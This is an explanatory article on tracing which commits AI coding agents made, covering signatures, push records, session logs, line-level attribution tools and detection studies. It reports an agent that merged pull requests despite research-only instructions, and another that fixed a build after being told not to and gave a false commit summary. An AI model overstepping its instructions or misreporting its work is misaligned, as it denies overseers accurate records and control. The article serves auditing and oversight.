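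kody-w suggests a Generated-By trailer that forges would recognize and display, and a structured log of every copy, push and pull request a tool makes. The trailer would mainly help the maintainers, who had seen an established profile with real projects behind it. The log would have helped him find out sooner. Under the terms of service, he was responsible for the pull request in any case, since GitHub holds users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

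### 143 commits by "Test"

Giving an agent its own name doesn't guarantee that its commits will carry that name. *When Your Test Fixtures Rewrite Your Git Identity* (Bob, 2026), a post published under the name of an autonomous coding agent, reports that 143 of the agent's commits went out as "Test" with the address test@test.com. Nobody noticed for 22 hours.

The cause was a test that created a temporary repository and set a dummy name and email address for it. The agent's session had already set `GIT_DIR`, an environment variable that tells git which repository to use, and the test inherited it. Git therefore saved the dummy name in the real repository's settings and used it for every commit that followed. The agent started a session every 30 minutes and made between two and eight commits in each. The agent checked that each commit had succeeded but didn't check whose name was on it.

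The post recommends adding the `--local` option to the test's commands. That probably would not fix the problem, because git already saves such settings locally by default, and the inherited variable would still direct it to the real repository. The test needs to clear the variable. A second remedy is a script that runs before each commit and rejects names such as "Test". It would have stopped the first of the 143 commits, but it catches only the bad names on its list. A script that accepted only "Bob" would also catch a test that used a colleague's name, which would be much harder to spot in the history.

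A team searching for Bob's commits after a failure would have missed nearly a day of work. The post gives a command that changes the author of the old commits from "Test" to "Bob". This gives new hashes to those commits and everything built on them, and leaves "Test" as the committer. Git pushes with separate credentials, which the faulty setting did not affect, so the forge could still have identified the account that uploaded the commits.

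### What a separate account costs

In *GitHub Apps*, herwinz points out that a service account on GitHub takes up a paid license and needs a long-lived token, which someone has to store securely. An app needs neither. GitLab's *Service accounts* lists a limit of 100 accounts for free groups on GitLab.com and no limit for paying customers. The combined identity for agent and person requires a paid plan, though, so a team on the free plan can identify its agents but needs another way to record who was directing them.

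Permissions take more work when an agent has its own account. GitHub warns that a repository rule accepting commits only from certain authors can block Copilot until an administrator makes an exception for it. Using one account for several agents saves effort, especially when each person gets only one free machine account. However, GitLab advises against relying too much on shared accounts because the same user might then appear to have both written and reviewed a merge request.

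Letting agents use a person's account also causes problems. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* notes that teams quickly reach GitHub's limit on automated requests when every tool runs as an individual user, and recommends using an app instead. An agent that uses a person's account also has all of that person's permissions. Manji reports that in August, a Bashi AI session whose instructions allowed only research merged two of the team's pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The lead found out from a routine query, not from the session's report. An account without permission to merge would have prevented the merges, regardless of how the session interpreted its instructions.

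For a team on GitHub, an app mainly takes up an administrator's time. That may be hard to justify for one developer with one agent, since the developer can usually remember what the agent did last week. It is easier to justify when several people direct agents in the same repository, because no one person remembers everything the agents did.

### Keeping the responsible person in the record

Cockayne's objection to naming agents in trailers applies even more strongly to agent accounts, because if the author is a bot, a reader may not know which person has to answer for the change. bcachefs' *First Commits* (2026), a post in the voice of an agent that works on the bcachefs filesystem, describes any later faults in the three commits the agent authored under its own name as the agent's to fix. An agent may well be able to repair the code, but a company or a user with a complaint still needs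 a person. In this case they would have one, because the commits also carry the line "Reviewed-by: Kent Overstreet", which names the project's maintainer.

Recording both names answers most of the objection. Copilot's commits list the person as co-author, and GitLab's list the person as committer. GitLab says its audit log entries since version 19.3 give the service account's name followed by "on behalf of" and the person's username. GitHub's audit log for large organizations has fields for the user, the agent's session and whether the actor was an agent. GitHub advises those organizations to treat the person who started the agent as the first reviewer, with the approver sharing responsibility for the result.

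The choice of field affects how well the second name survives. A co-author line is part of the commit message, so a squash can remove it like any other trailer. GitLab's committer field is safer from message edits, and GitLab keeps the person as the committer when a service account rebases a merge request.

The person who sets an agent's task may not own the account it uses. GitHub lets several people direct one machine account but holds its owner responsible for what it does. If Dana sets up the team's bot and a colleague uses it to change the invoice code, the account leads back to Dana, who may know nothing about the change. The colleague's name therefore has to be on the commit or in the session's record.

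Scheduled agents are the hardest to fit into this scheme because nobody starts the individual runs. When a scheduled agent commits on GitLab, the service account is both author and committer. A team can still name an owner for each automation, but it has to keep that record itself and update it when the owner changes jobs.

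## What a signature or a push record proves

Giving an agent its own name helps only if other people can't use that name. Git accepts any name in the author and committer lines, and GitHub can make a false one look convincing. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* explains that GitHub matches the email address in a commit to a registered account and links to that account's profile. An impostor made one commit, dated January 2026, that appears to be by Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel. GitHub shows commits from any copy of a repository under the original's address, so this commit's web address places it in one of GitHub's own repositories, even though nobody ever merged it there.

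An impostor can easily copy an agent's name and email address. A commit signature is harder to fake because it requires a private key. So is the forge's record of who pushed a commit, because it comes from the login rather than the commit.

### How git signs a commit

Signing uses a pair of keys. Dana keeps the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check what she signed. When she runs `git commit -S`, git assembles the text of the commit as usual and passes it to a separate signing program. The program computes a hash of the text and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Git then inserts the signature as an extra header:

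```
tree 7c1e09
parent e52b4d
author Dana Ortiz <dana@example.com> 1791000000 +0000
committer Dana Ortiz <dana@example.com> 1791000000 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
 (the encoded signature)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Round invoice totals to the nearest cent
```

Finally, git computes the commit's ID from the full text, including the signature. To check the commit later, git removes the signature and has the signing program check it against the remaining text using Dana's public key. The check fails if even one character of that text has changed. The signature also covers the code, because the tree line identifies the exact contents of every file. It covers any trailers too, so nobody can alter them unnoticed, but it doesn't prove that they were true when Dana signed them.

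Git does not require the names in a commit to match the name on the signing key. An example in Git's manual has an author called "A U Thor", a committer called "C O Mitter" and a valid signature from "Eris Discordia". The signing program adds a warning that nothing indicates the signature belongs to the key's supposed owner. A valid signature shows only that someone with that key approved the content. Linking the key to a person or an agent requires other evidence.

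### What the Verified badge means

GitHub supplies that link by checking signatures against its users' accounts. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit gets a "Verified" badge if its signature passes and an "Unverified" label if it fails. An unsigned commit gets no label by default. GitHub checks GPG and SSH signatures, the two most common types, against the public keys that people have added to their accounts. The badge's reliability therefore depends on the account's security, since someone who took over Dana's account could add their own key.

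The badge also doesn't confirm the author. If Dana uses her own key to sign a commit that names an agent as the author and her as the committer, GitHub marks it Verified unless someone has turned on vigilant mode for the agent's account. This setting is off by default. When it is on, GitHub marks the commit "Partially verified", because the signature doesn't show that the author agreed to it. GitHub also then marks unsigned commits in the agent's name as Unverified.

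GitHub checks a signature when someone first pushes the commit, then keeps the result permanently. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* explains that a service outage or a change of keys could previously make old commits appear unverified. However, if a thief signs commits with an agent's leaked key in March and the team revokes the key in April, the March commits keep their "Verified" badges. The team has to find them another way, such as by listing everything the key signed after the leak.

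The stored result includes the time of the check, which can help with such a search. A committer can give a commit any date but can't choose when GitHub verifies it. A signed commit dated 2019 with a verification time of last Tuesday deserves a closer look, unless it really is older than this feature, because GitHub stored results for those commits the next time it checked them.

A commit's signature may be lost in merging. After a rebase and merge, GitHub cannot sign the new copies of the commits because it doesn't have the committer's private key. The commit created by a squash merge also lacks the original signatures. To get signed commits onto main, a developer can rebase locally, sign the new commits and push them.

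### Commits that GitHub signs for an account

GitHub signs some commits with its own key. If Dana edits a file on the website, GitHub creates and signs the commit, so she doesn't need a key.

Programs can do much the same through `createCommitOnBranch`, which GitHub's *A simpler API for authoring commits* (2021) introduced. The program sends the file changes and a message, and GitHub creates and signs the commit. An app can use it under its own name or on behalf of a user. GitHub's documentation states that the caller can't choose the author, who is always the owner of the login used to make the request. Another GitHub interface lets the caller set the author and committer, but GitHub won't sign a bot's commit if the request sets either one.

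A commit that GitHub has signed this way is therefore good evidence of which account's login was used, but weaker evidence of who used it. Dana, her local agent and a thief with her access token could each make the same request, and GitHub would sign the commit.

### Copilot before and after it signed

*GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a blog post from June 2025, showed that a commit under Copilot's name might not be Copilot's work. The blogger downloaded a repository in which Copilot had worked, copied the identity from its commits and used it on a new commit. On GitHub, the new commit looked like Copilot's work. It had no Verified badge, but neither did Copilot's genuine commits, because Copilot didn't sign them then.

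The blogger's organization required signed commits, which kept Copilot's work out of the repository. No setting would make Copilot sign its commits or exempt it from the rule. The blogger turned the rule off and argued that this was a reasonable trade-off, because the team still had code review and security scanning, and GitHub signed the final merge into main. That may be right for the security of the code, but it weakened attribution, because anyone who could push to the repository could also pass off their commits as Copilot's.

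Copilot's signed commits have had the badge since April 2026. GitHub says the badge shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Signing also lets the agent work in repositories that require signatures. A recent commit in Copilot's name without the badge is therefore suspicious, although a rebase and merge on GitHub can also leave a commit without one. In that case, the signed original should still be visible in the pull request. A missing badge is not suspicious on commits from before April 2026.

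### A lasting record of the pusher

On 12 October 2026, GitHub began keeping a permanent record, for some customers, of the logged-in user who pushed each commit (*Push attribution for commits in limited public preview*, 2026). The website and API show the pusher next to the author and committer. GitHub's main concern is an attacker who takes over a minor account and pushes commits in a trusted maintainer's name.

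Administrators can also turn on a rule called `Committer must match pusher`, which blocks a push if the pusher has not verified the committer's email address with GitHub. The rule would block an agent that uses a bot's name but pushes with Dana's login. It would also have stopped Bob's misnamed "Test" commits at the first push. As GitHub describes it, though, the rule would also stop Dana from pushing a commit that a colleague had made, so teams whose members push each other's commits may find it too strict.

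The rule doesn't check the author line. It also can't detect a local agent that uses Dana's name and login throughout, because the committer address still matches her account. Only GitHub Enterprise customers can join the preview, and they have to ask their account team for access. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention commits from before the preview, so a team that joins now can't count on being able to look up who pushed last year's commits.

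### Four cases compared

The table shows what each kind of evidence would establish if Dana's rounding fix had reached GitHub in four different ways.

| Case | What the signature establishes | What the push record establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent signs with its own key | Someone with the agent's key approved this exact content | The agent's account pushed it, if the agent has its own login | Who asked for the change, and whether anyone else could use the key |
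| An agent signs with Dana's key | Someone with Dana's key approved the content | Dana's account pushed it | Whether Dana or the agent wrote it, and whether she read it |
| A person poses as an agent | Nothing if there is no signature; otherwise, that the key is not the agent's | The person's account pushed it, or an account they had broken into | Who was using the account, and who or what wrote the code |
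| GitHub signs the commit | GitHub created it for a logged-in account, and nobody has changed it since | Unclear, because GitHub's announcement covers only pushed commits | Whether the account's owner, an agent or an intruder was using the login |

A signature from an agent's own key is the strongest evidence that the agent signed the commit when no person can reach the key. Copilot's cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers, so Dana can't sign as Copilot. If she gives a local agent a key stored on her laptop, she can also sign with it, as can any other program that can read the file.

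An agent can easily end up signing with a developer's key. If Dana has set git to sign all her commits, her local agent's commits get her signature too, unless the key requires a passphrase or a touch every time. The badge then makes the record look more certain but doesn't show whether Dana or the agent wrote the code. Bashi AI would have had this problem with its shared login even if every commit had a valid signature.

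A person who poses as an agent will usually leave the commit unsigned, but a missing signature is weak evidence of impersonation because it can have innocent causes. ramimac.me lists several. For example, the developer may have no key, or an AI tool may have helped with the commit. The account that pushed the commit is better evidence. If the commit names an agent with its own account but a developer's account pushed it, either someone set the agent up badly or someone is using its name.

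### Malware that committed as "claude"

In 2026, attackers had a practical reason to pose as agents, since maintainers were used to routine commits from them. *IronWorm* (2026), by the software security company JFrog, describes malware that used stolen logins to add malicious commits to its victims' repositories. JFrog counted 57 such commits across nine GitHub organizations. A search for one commit message and the address `claude@users.noreply.github.com` found 14 of them, some dated years before Claude existed, including one that appeared to be 13 years old.

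GitHub's log of automated runs showed that the commits had actually been pushed within the previous few days, from the account of a developer whose login the malware had stolen. The malware had dated each commit to match the last genuine one in the repository, so a victim who looked only at commits dated that week would have missed them.

The 14 commits also had "claude" in the author line with a GitHub address, unlike Claude Code's default trailer. A victim could have used that difference to separate them from ordinary Claude Code commits, but it is a weak test because the next attacker can copy the usual format.

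*The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) is a victim's account of a different attack that June. Five malicious commits appeared in Florescu's repositories within 49 seconds, all in the name of `github-actions`, the account behind GitHub's automation. GitHub signs its own bot's commits but reported these as unsigned, so Florescu concluded that they were forged. His workflow settings gave his automation no permission to change code, which supported his conclusion.

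The missing signature ruled out the bot but didn't show who had pushed the commits. Florescu's everyday commits were also unsigned, so the forgeries looked like his work in that respect. The pusher could have used several kinds of login, including access tokens and connected apps, and Florescu believed only GitHub's logs could show which one. He couldn't read his account's security log because GitHub had suspended the account. When he published his post on the third day, he had received one reply from GitHub support and still didn't know which login had been used.

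### When the malicious commit is the one with the badge

In August 2026, attackers took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used JavaScript package, and GitHub marked some of their malicious commits "Verified". The timeline in Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) begins with an unsigned commit at 09:02. Two minutes later, five commits that GitHub had signed for `github-actions[bot]` appeared within four seconds. At 09:08, a comment from the maintainer's account warned people not to merge anything until someone had investigated. The same account had opened a pull request a few minutes earlier, during the attack, so the account name doesn't show whether the owner or the intruder took a given action.

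WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports the security firm SafeDep's finding that the maintainer's previous 29 commits were all signed and verified. The attacker's unsigned commits stood out against that history, but the signed bot commits did not, so someone who reviewed only commits without a "Verified" badge would have missed them. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) explains that the badge proved GitHub had signed the commit, not that the maintainer had authorized it.

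WorkOS says that the bot's name was forged and that anyone with write access can enter any author on a commit that GitHub signs. GitHub's documentation contradicts this. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had obtained a login that belonged to GitHub's automation. Datadog found that the malware could use such logins to write to a repository's branches, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the bot's name was correct and the badge accurately identified the login, but the attacker was using it.

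There is similar doubt about "claude" in this attack. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that the malware's commits had "claude" as the author, and advises victims to search for the same GitHub address that IronWorm used. Aguirre, in *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, adds that these commits would appear as Verified. He based this claim on text he decoded from the malware, not on commits he traced, and GitHub's rule that the caller can't choose the author counts against the claim. A commit could still be Verified and mention Claude in a trailer. WorkOS relays a report by the security firm Aikido of a false Co-authored-by line for "claude". Victims therefore needed to search both the author field and the trailers, and to include commits with a Verified badge.

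Sorting by author could also mislead the investigation. Cycode's *No install required* warns that a team that does so will investigate an AI agent when the real problem is a person's compromised account. The team might spend hours reading the agent's prompts while the stolen login still worked. It might also revert the agent's genuine changes, which were unrelated to the attack.

JFrog instead advises victims to start from the compromised account and check every repository it could write to for backdated commits and for agent or bot names in places where those tools don't normally work. The IronWorm victim's account had made around 4,500 contributions to private projects that month, so the commits JFrog could see may have been a small part of the total.

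A record of the pusher would make that check much faster, because the team could list what the compromised account had pushed and ignore the names in the commits. The `Committer must match pusher` rule would probably have blocked the 14 IronWorm commits that the search found, since their committer was "claude" and a developer's account pushed them. An attacker who knew about the rule could get past it by using the developer's own name, and the team would then have to separate those commits from the developer's real work.

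## Session logs and line-by-line records

A push record can identify the account that delivered a change, but not what anyone asked the agent to do, which the session log usually shows. The harness writes the log while the agent works, and Claude Code saves it on the developer's machine as a JSON file, a text format for structured data. These files add up quickly, and the software blogger Willison (2025) reported having 379 MB of them.

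### What a log adds to a commit

Suppose Dana asked Claude Code to make invoice totals match the sum of their line items. The agent read the export code, ran the tests, edited one file, ran a command that recalculated old totals in a shared test database, and committed. The commit contains the edited file and a message. The session log also records Dana's request, each command with its output, and the change to the database, which reverting the commit would not undo. It covers any other commits the agent made in that session too.

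According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, which documents the files Claude Code keeps, the transcript includes anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. It can also include the instruction files Claude Code loaded, which help explain a change that came from a standing rule Dana had forgotten rather than from her prompt.

A log may also preserve a reason that nobody could work out from the code. Git AI's *git-ai*, the introduction to a tool that links code to logs, gives the example of a program that avoids a ready-made library for sending usage data. An agent that can read the log could explain that the developer had said not to delay the program's exit, so the program saves the data first and sends it in the background. With only the code, an agent could describe how the files fit together but not why. The vendor chose this example, but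 the reason would be missing from the code wherever an instruction is recorded only in the log.

### When the agent's summary is false

In *The commit message was the whole instrument panel*, Cockayne (2026) describes asking an agent to find out why an automated build was failing and telling it not to fix the problem. The agent fixed it anyway. In its commit message, it reported only that it had added a configuration file, but that file was already in the repository.

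The commit message bothered Cockayne more than the fix did. When an agent oversteps and admits it, he can revert the commit. But he uses commit messages to decide which changes to read closely, so a false one leaves him wrongly believing he understands the repository.

A session log contains both the agent's tool calls, which the harness logs during the work, and the agent's summary, which the model writes afterwards and can get wrong. An investigator has to separate them. The agent's closing reply deserves no more trust than its commit message, since the same model wrote both.

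In Cockayne's case, git alone could have exposed the false claim. The configuration file was already in the parent commit's snapshot, so git would not have listed it as new. A session log would also have recorded the instruction not to fix anything, which Cockayne otherwise had only from memory. He doesn't mention consulting a log. His account covers one commit, so it doesn't show how often agents misdescribe their work.

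A logged tool call shows only what the agent tried to do, so the reader must also check the result to see whether it worked. The one matching error Manji found at Bashi AI came from crediting a merge to a command that had stopped before finishing. A local log is an ordinary file, so an agent that can run commands as Dana could in principle edit it.

### From the commit to the log

To find the log for a local agent's commit, Dana may have to compare the commit's time with the session files on her laptop. Copilot's cloud agent makes this easier by adding the log's address to each commit message in an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer. This command lists the addresses next to the commit IDs:

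```
git log --format="%h %(trailers:key=Agent-Logs-Url,valueonly)"
```

GitHub also intends the link to the session log for later audits. Someone who copies the repository gets the link but not the log, so access still depends on GitHub. A squash merge can drop the link along with the other trailers, and a reader then has to look for it in the original commits on the pull request. GitHub describes the link as permanent, but its announcement gives no retention period for the log.

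### How long a log lasts

Claude Code deletes local transcripts after a set number of days, currently 30 by default. Dana committed her rounding fix on 3 October 2026, so Claude Code would delete the log in early November. If a customer found wrong totals in an annual statement the following January, the commit and its trailer would still exist, but nobody could look up what Dana had asked for. Claude Code deletes the session's temporary files, such as helper scripts, with the log, though the operating system may clear them sooner.

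The `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls how long Claude Code keeps session logs. Its minimum is 1, and Claude Code rejects 0, so no value turns deletion off. Willison suggests 99999, which postpones deletion for about 274 years. An organization can set one period for all its machines through managed settings. A longer period doesn't restore logs that have already been deleted, so a team has to set it before it needs the logs.

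How long Claude Code keeps a session's transcript depends partly on which application the developer used. Since version 2.1.248, it has by default kept transcripts indefinitely if the user started or last continued the session in Claude Desktop or Cowork, two other Anthropic products. A separate setting, `desktopSessionCleanupPeriodDays`, can limit how long these transcripts are kept. If the organization has set `cleanupPeriodDays` through managed settings, that period applies to them instead.

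Retention policies differ between vendors, so a team that uses several agents has to check each one's. Coder's *Data Retention* also gives a default of 30 days for agent conversations on Coder's development platform, but this applies only to conversations that someone has archived, and an administrator can turn deletion off.

### Which lines came from which session

A trailer covers a whole commit and a log covers a whole session, so neither directly identifies the lines an agent wrote. Lamb, a programmer, works around this with a small script that adds a tag such as `[AI:Codex]` to the author's name whenever it starts an agent. `git blame` then shows both the developer's name and the tag beside every line the agent committed.

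The method fails if Lamb commits the agent's work by hand, because the commit then lacks the tag. Squashing commits also breaks it. If the agent makes the squashed commit, every line gets the tag, including those a person wrote, and if Lamb makes it, no lines do. Lamb considers this acceptable for personal projects but is less sure about small teams.

Git AI, an open-source extension to git, avoids the problem by recording lines as the agent writes them. Suppose Dana corrects a comment by hand and then asks Claude Code for the rounding fix:

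1. Just before the agent edits the file, Git AI saves a checkpoint, which records what has changed since the previous one. It marks Dana's correction as human work.
2. Just after the edit, Git AI saves another checkpoint and marks the new lines as the agent's.
3. When Dana or the agent commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of files, line ranges and sessions. It attaches this list to the commit as a git note.

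A shortened, invented note for Dana's fix might look like this:

```
src/invoice.ts
  a1b2c3d4e5f6a7b8 14-19,23
---
{
  "schema_version": "authorship/3.0.0",
  "prompts": {
    "a1b2c3d4e5f6a7b8": {
      "agent_id": { "tool": "claude", "model": "opus-5.5" },
      "human_author": "Dana Ortiz <dana@example.com>",
      "total_additions": 9,
      "accepted_lines": 7,
      "messages_url": "(link to the session log)"
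    }
  }
}
```

The second line gives the session's ID and the numbers of the lines the agent wrote, 14 to 19 and 23. It added nine lines during the session, and seven of them reached the commit. Newer versions of Git AI also link each line to the tool call that produced it.

The line numbers are correct only for that commit, since later edits move the code up or down. To identify the source of a line in the current file, Git AI uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line and its number in that commit, then looks up that number in the commit's note.

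Rebasing changes commit hashes, so git notes would normally stay attached to the old commits. According to its version 1.0 announcement, Git AI goes through the new commits in order, matches their lines to the lines it had attributed on the old branch, and writes new notes. After a squash, it combines the old notes into one that still separates Dana's lines from the agent's, which a co-author trailer cannot do. Git AI also uploads its notes when the developer pushes and downloads them when the developer fetches, so they don't stay on one machine as git notes usually do.

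### A shared format for line records

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a format that any agent could write and any tool could read. con/serve's *git ai* lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's agent Jules and Cognition, the maker of Devin, among its backers. In the January draft, version 0.1.0, a record of the same fix would look roughly like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "(a unique ID for this record)",
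  "timestamp": "2026-10-03T04:00:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "(full commit hash)" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "src/invoice.ts",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the conversation)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
      "ranges": [
        { "start_line": 14, "end_line": 19 },
        { "start_line": 23, "end_line": 23 }
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The lookup also starts with `git blame`, which finds the commit for a line. The record for that commit links the line to the conversation. The contributor can be labeled human, AI, mixed or unknown, and "mixed" would suit lines that the agent drafted and Dana rewrote. A range can also include a hash of its contents, so a tool can recognize the same lines after someone moves them to another file.

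The draft leaves the hardest parts to each tool, including where to store the records and how to update them after a rebase, when the recorded hash belongs to a commit that is no longer on the branch. A record that contains its own commit's hash can't be a file in that commit, because git computes the hash partly from the files, so it has to go in a note, a database or a later commit. The commit hash and the conversation link are both optional, so a valid record may not help anyone find the log.

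### How Git AI has lost attribution

Git AI has lost attribution in some cases, although its documentation promises that "attribution is never lost". Its release notes, *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering*, report that several teams had notes go missing or name the wrong author after squash merges, after rebases, and in pull requests from forks (copies of a repository under another account). Git AI fixed these cases and added tests for them.

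Git AI's *Changelog* shows that some teams were still losing attribution under heavy load after the fixes, so Git AI rewrote all the code that carries attribution through rebases, squashes and similar operations. It now tests random sequences of these operations. An earlier bug had put notes on unrelated merge commits during a rebase, which is arguably worse than losing them because it creates false evidence. The changelog doesn't count the affected commits, so it gives no error rate. Notes made with older versions may be incomplete.

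Merging on a forge's website causes a more basic problem because the forge's servers don't run Git AI. Git AI's *Build DIY Dashboards* explains that a squash or rebase there does not preserve the notes. The team has to add an automated job to every repository to rewrite the notes after each merge. Git AI provides this job for GitHub and GitLab but not for Bitbucket or Azure Repos. Without it, a team that squashes every pull request on the website could lose far more attribution than it would from any of the bugs.

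Git AI also depends on agents reporting their edits in a form it recognizes. Copilot's command-line tool, Codex's desktop app and Cursor each renamed their editing tools or added a new one, which "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated to recognize them. If the notes list no agent for a line, that is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

When a commit has no note, Git AI can infer a cloud agent from the author's email address or username, according to its changelog. This conflicts with Git AI's front page, *Track AI Code all the way to production*, which states that the tool never uses heuristics to detect AI code. The inference is convenient for agents that commit under their own names, but anyone can copy an address, as the IronWorm attackers did. Someone investigating a suspicious commit should check whether it has a note before relying on the agent's name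 in Git AI's output.

Git AI now belongs to OpenAI, according to a banner on its website. The only dated evidence of the change in ownership, in Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), is a news listing of 13 September with a headline about OpenAI hiring Git AI's founders to help Codex "prove its ROI" (return on investment). OpenAI, which makes Codex, therefore owns a tool that teams use to compare Codex with its rivals, which is a reason to treat those comparisons with some care. The ownership matters less to a team looking for one bad change, because the software is open source and anyone with the notes can read them in git with `git log --show-notes=ai`.

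### Inferring the agent at commit time

The payments company Block takes a different approach. Block's *aittributor* is a hook that looks for signs of an agent and adds a Co-authored-by trailer for the first one it finds. It checks in this order:

1. Environment variables that a particular agent sets.
2. The programs that started the commit command, in case one of them is an agent.
3. Other running programs, in case an agent is working in the same repository.
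4. Session files that show an agent was recently active there.

The first two checks are good evidence that an agent ran the commit, but the other two show only that one was in use around that time. If Dana asked Claude Code how other accounting programs round their totals, closed it, and then wrote the fix herself, aittributor could still list Claude as a co-author.

Block accepts this bias because it considers undercounting harder to correct than occasional overcounting. This makes sense for a team searching after a failed deployment, since reading an irrelevant commit takes a few minutes, while missing the relevant one could leave the fault in place. But the bias makes the trailer less reliable as evidence about any single commit. The trailer also uses the same Anthropic address as Claude Code's own, so a search by address would mix Block's inferences with trailers that Claude Code added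 itself.

Git AI can miss an agent's edits, whereas aittributor is more likely to credit an agent that did no work. Aittributor can also miss an agent that exits before the commit or whose session files the hook can't read. It names at most one agent per commit, so if Codex wrote the code and Claude Code committed it, the trailer would probably name only Claude. A team could run both tools and examine the commits where they disagree, but neither tool would show how carefully Dana had read the code.

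### Secrets and personal data in stored logs

A log that includes everything an agent read also includes information nobody meant to keep. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If the agent opens a file that contains a password, or a command prints one, the password goes into the transcript. If Dana pastes in a customer's invoice to show the rounding error, the customer's name and the amounts go in too.

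Anthropic suggests shortening the retention period or setting an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY`, so that Claude Code doesn't write transcripts. Both reduce the exposure but leave investigators with less evidence. Anthropic also suggests rules that stop the agent from reading credential files, which are the better place to start because they remove very little evidence. These rules won't stop the logs from recording a password that appears in a command's output or a customer's details that Dana pastes in, so a team that keeps logs for a year still needs to control who can read them.

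Storing the logs in the repository would make this harder, since everyone who copied the repository could get them too. Git AI puts only a link in the note and keeps the transcript elsewhere, which can be a local database for one person. For teams, it offers a shared store with access controls and filters for secrets and personal data, though the filters can miss some. The note still contains Dana's name and email address, but her commit already has both.

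Privacy rules can also keep a log from the people who need it. In a recent version of Git AI's team platform, only the person who created a session can read its raw transcript. This protects the invoice that Dana pasted in, but if a deployment fails while she is on holiday, a colleague could follow the note to the right session and still be unable to read the transcript.

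## What share of agent commits can be recognised

A team that searches its history for every trailer, account name and git note will still miss some agent commits. The number missed is hard to measure because they look like commits made by people.

Precision and recall measure how well such a search works. Suppose agents made 100 of last month's commits in Dana's repository. Her search returns 40 commits, 38 by agents and two by Devin, a human colleague. Precision is the share of results that are correct, here 38 out of 40, or 95%. Recall is the share of all agent commits that the search found, here 38 out of 100, or 38%. After a failed deployment, low precision means Dana spends some time reading commits that agents didn't make, while low recall can leave the faulty change in place.

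### Why recall is usually unknown

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can read a sample of the detected commits. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched more than 1.2 million commits for agents' names among the authors and co-authors. They found 48,563 agent commits, read 500 of them and judged all 500 to be correctly identified. They labeled the remaining commits "non-agent". Measuring recall would require knowing how many of those also came from agents, which is rarely possible to tell by reading them.

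Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request whose origin remains unsettled. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had helped only with autocompletion. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits were marked as involving AI. A study that treats unmarked commits as human would count these as human work even if the maintainer was right.

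Some "human" labels are certainly wrong. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that the AIDev research dataset labels as human because of the account that opened them, and found explicit agent marks in 334 (5%). Any agents that left no mark would add to that error.

Files in a repository can reveal an agent even when the commits don't. More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found signs of an agent had none in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it. Others may have left the agent out of their commit messages, since Robbes and colleagues also saw instruction files with a rule that the agent never sign a commit. Checking the files also misses some projects, because an estimated 20% of projects that have such files keep all of them out of the shared repository.

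### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several searches to try to miss fewer commits. They searched World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million Git repositories, for four kinds of trace, and checked a total of 495 sampled matches by hand.

| Trace | Example | Matches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
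| The agent's own account | OpenHands' account as author | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | Claude Code's co-author line | 75% to 91% |
| A tool's name added to a person's | "(aider)" after the author's name | 79% to 87% |
| A configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | 92% |

The ranges cover snapshots of the archive from October 2025 and April 2026. For configuration files, "correct" means only that the file was genuine, because a project can contain such a file even if nobody uses the agent.

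In the October snapshot, a search for Anthropic's address in the author field found 28,154 Claude Code commits. Including commits identified by marks in their messages raised the total to 850,157. The author-field search found 3.3% of that total, and using it alone would have placed Claude Code fifth among agents instead of second. According to Khosravani and Mockus, most studies of agent adoption rely on this kind of search.

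The best search method depends on the tool. For Claude Code, searching for marks in commit messages would alone have found more than 99% of the combined total. Aider, an open-source agent, is easier to find by the suffix it adds to developers' names. In an earlier snapshot, that suffix identified 25,215 commits by 355 people. The exact text searched for also matters. Khosravani and Mockus's first search for Replit, a platform that builds and commits apps for its users, matched four commits in the October snapshot. They found 312,705 after adding another line that Replit writes in its messages.

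The 3.3% is a relative recall, meaning one search's share of the commits found by all the searches combined, not of everything Claude Code committed. Khosravani and Mockus state that the absolute recall is unknown and treat 850,157 as a lower bound. But false matches inflate the count, and about a quarter of the message matches they checked in that snapshot were wrong. That error rate pools several agents and is probably lower for Claude Code because its trailer includes a distinctive address. The total is therefore probably too low, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum.

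### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with AIDev's collection of 932,791 agent pull requests. The two sources give almost opposite pictures of which agents developers use.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
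| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Pull request counts and commit searches also find mostly different repositories. AIDev lists 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests, but the commit search found Codex in only 37 of them. A count based on pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code during the same months.

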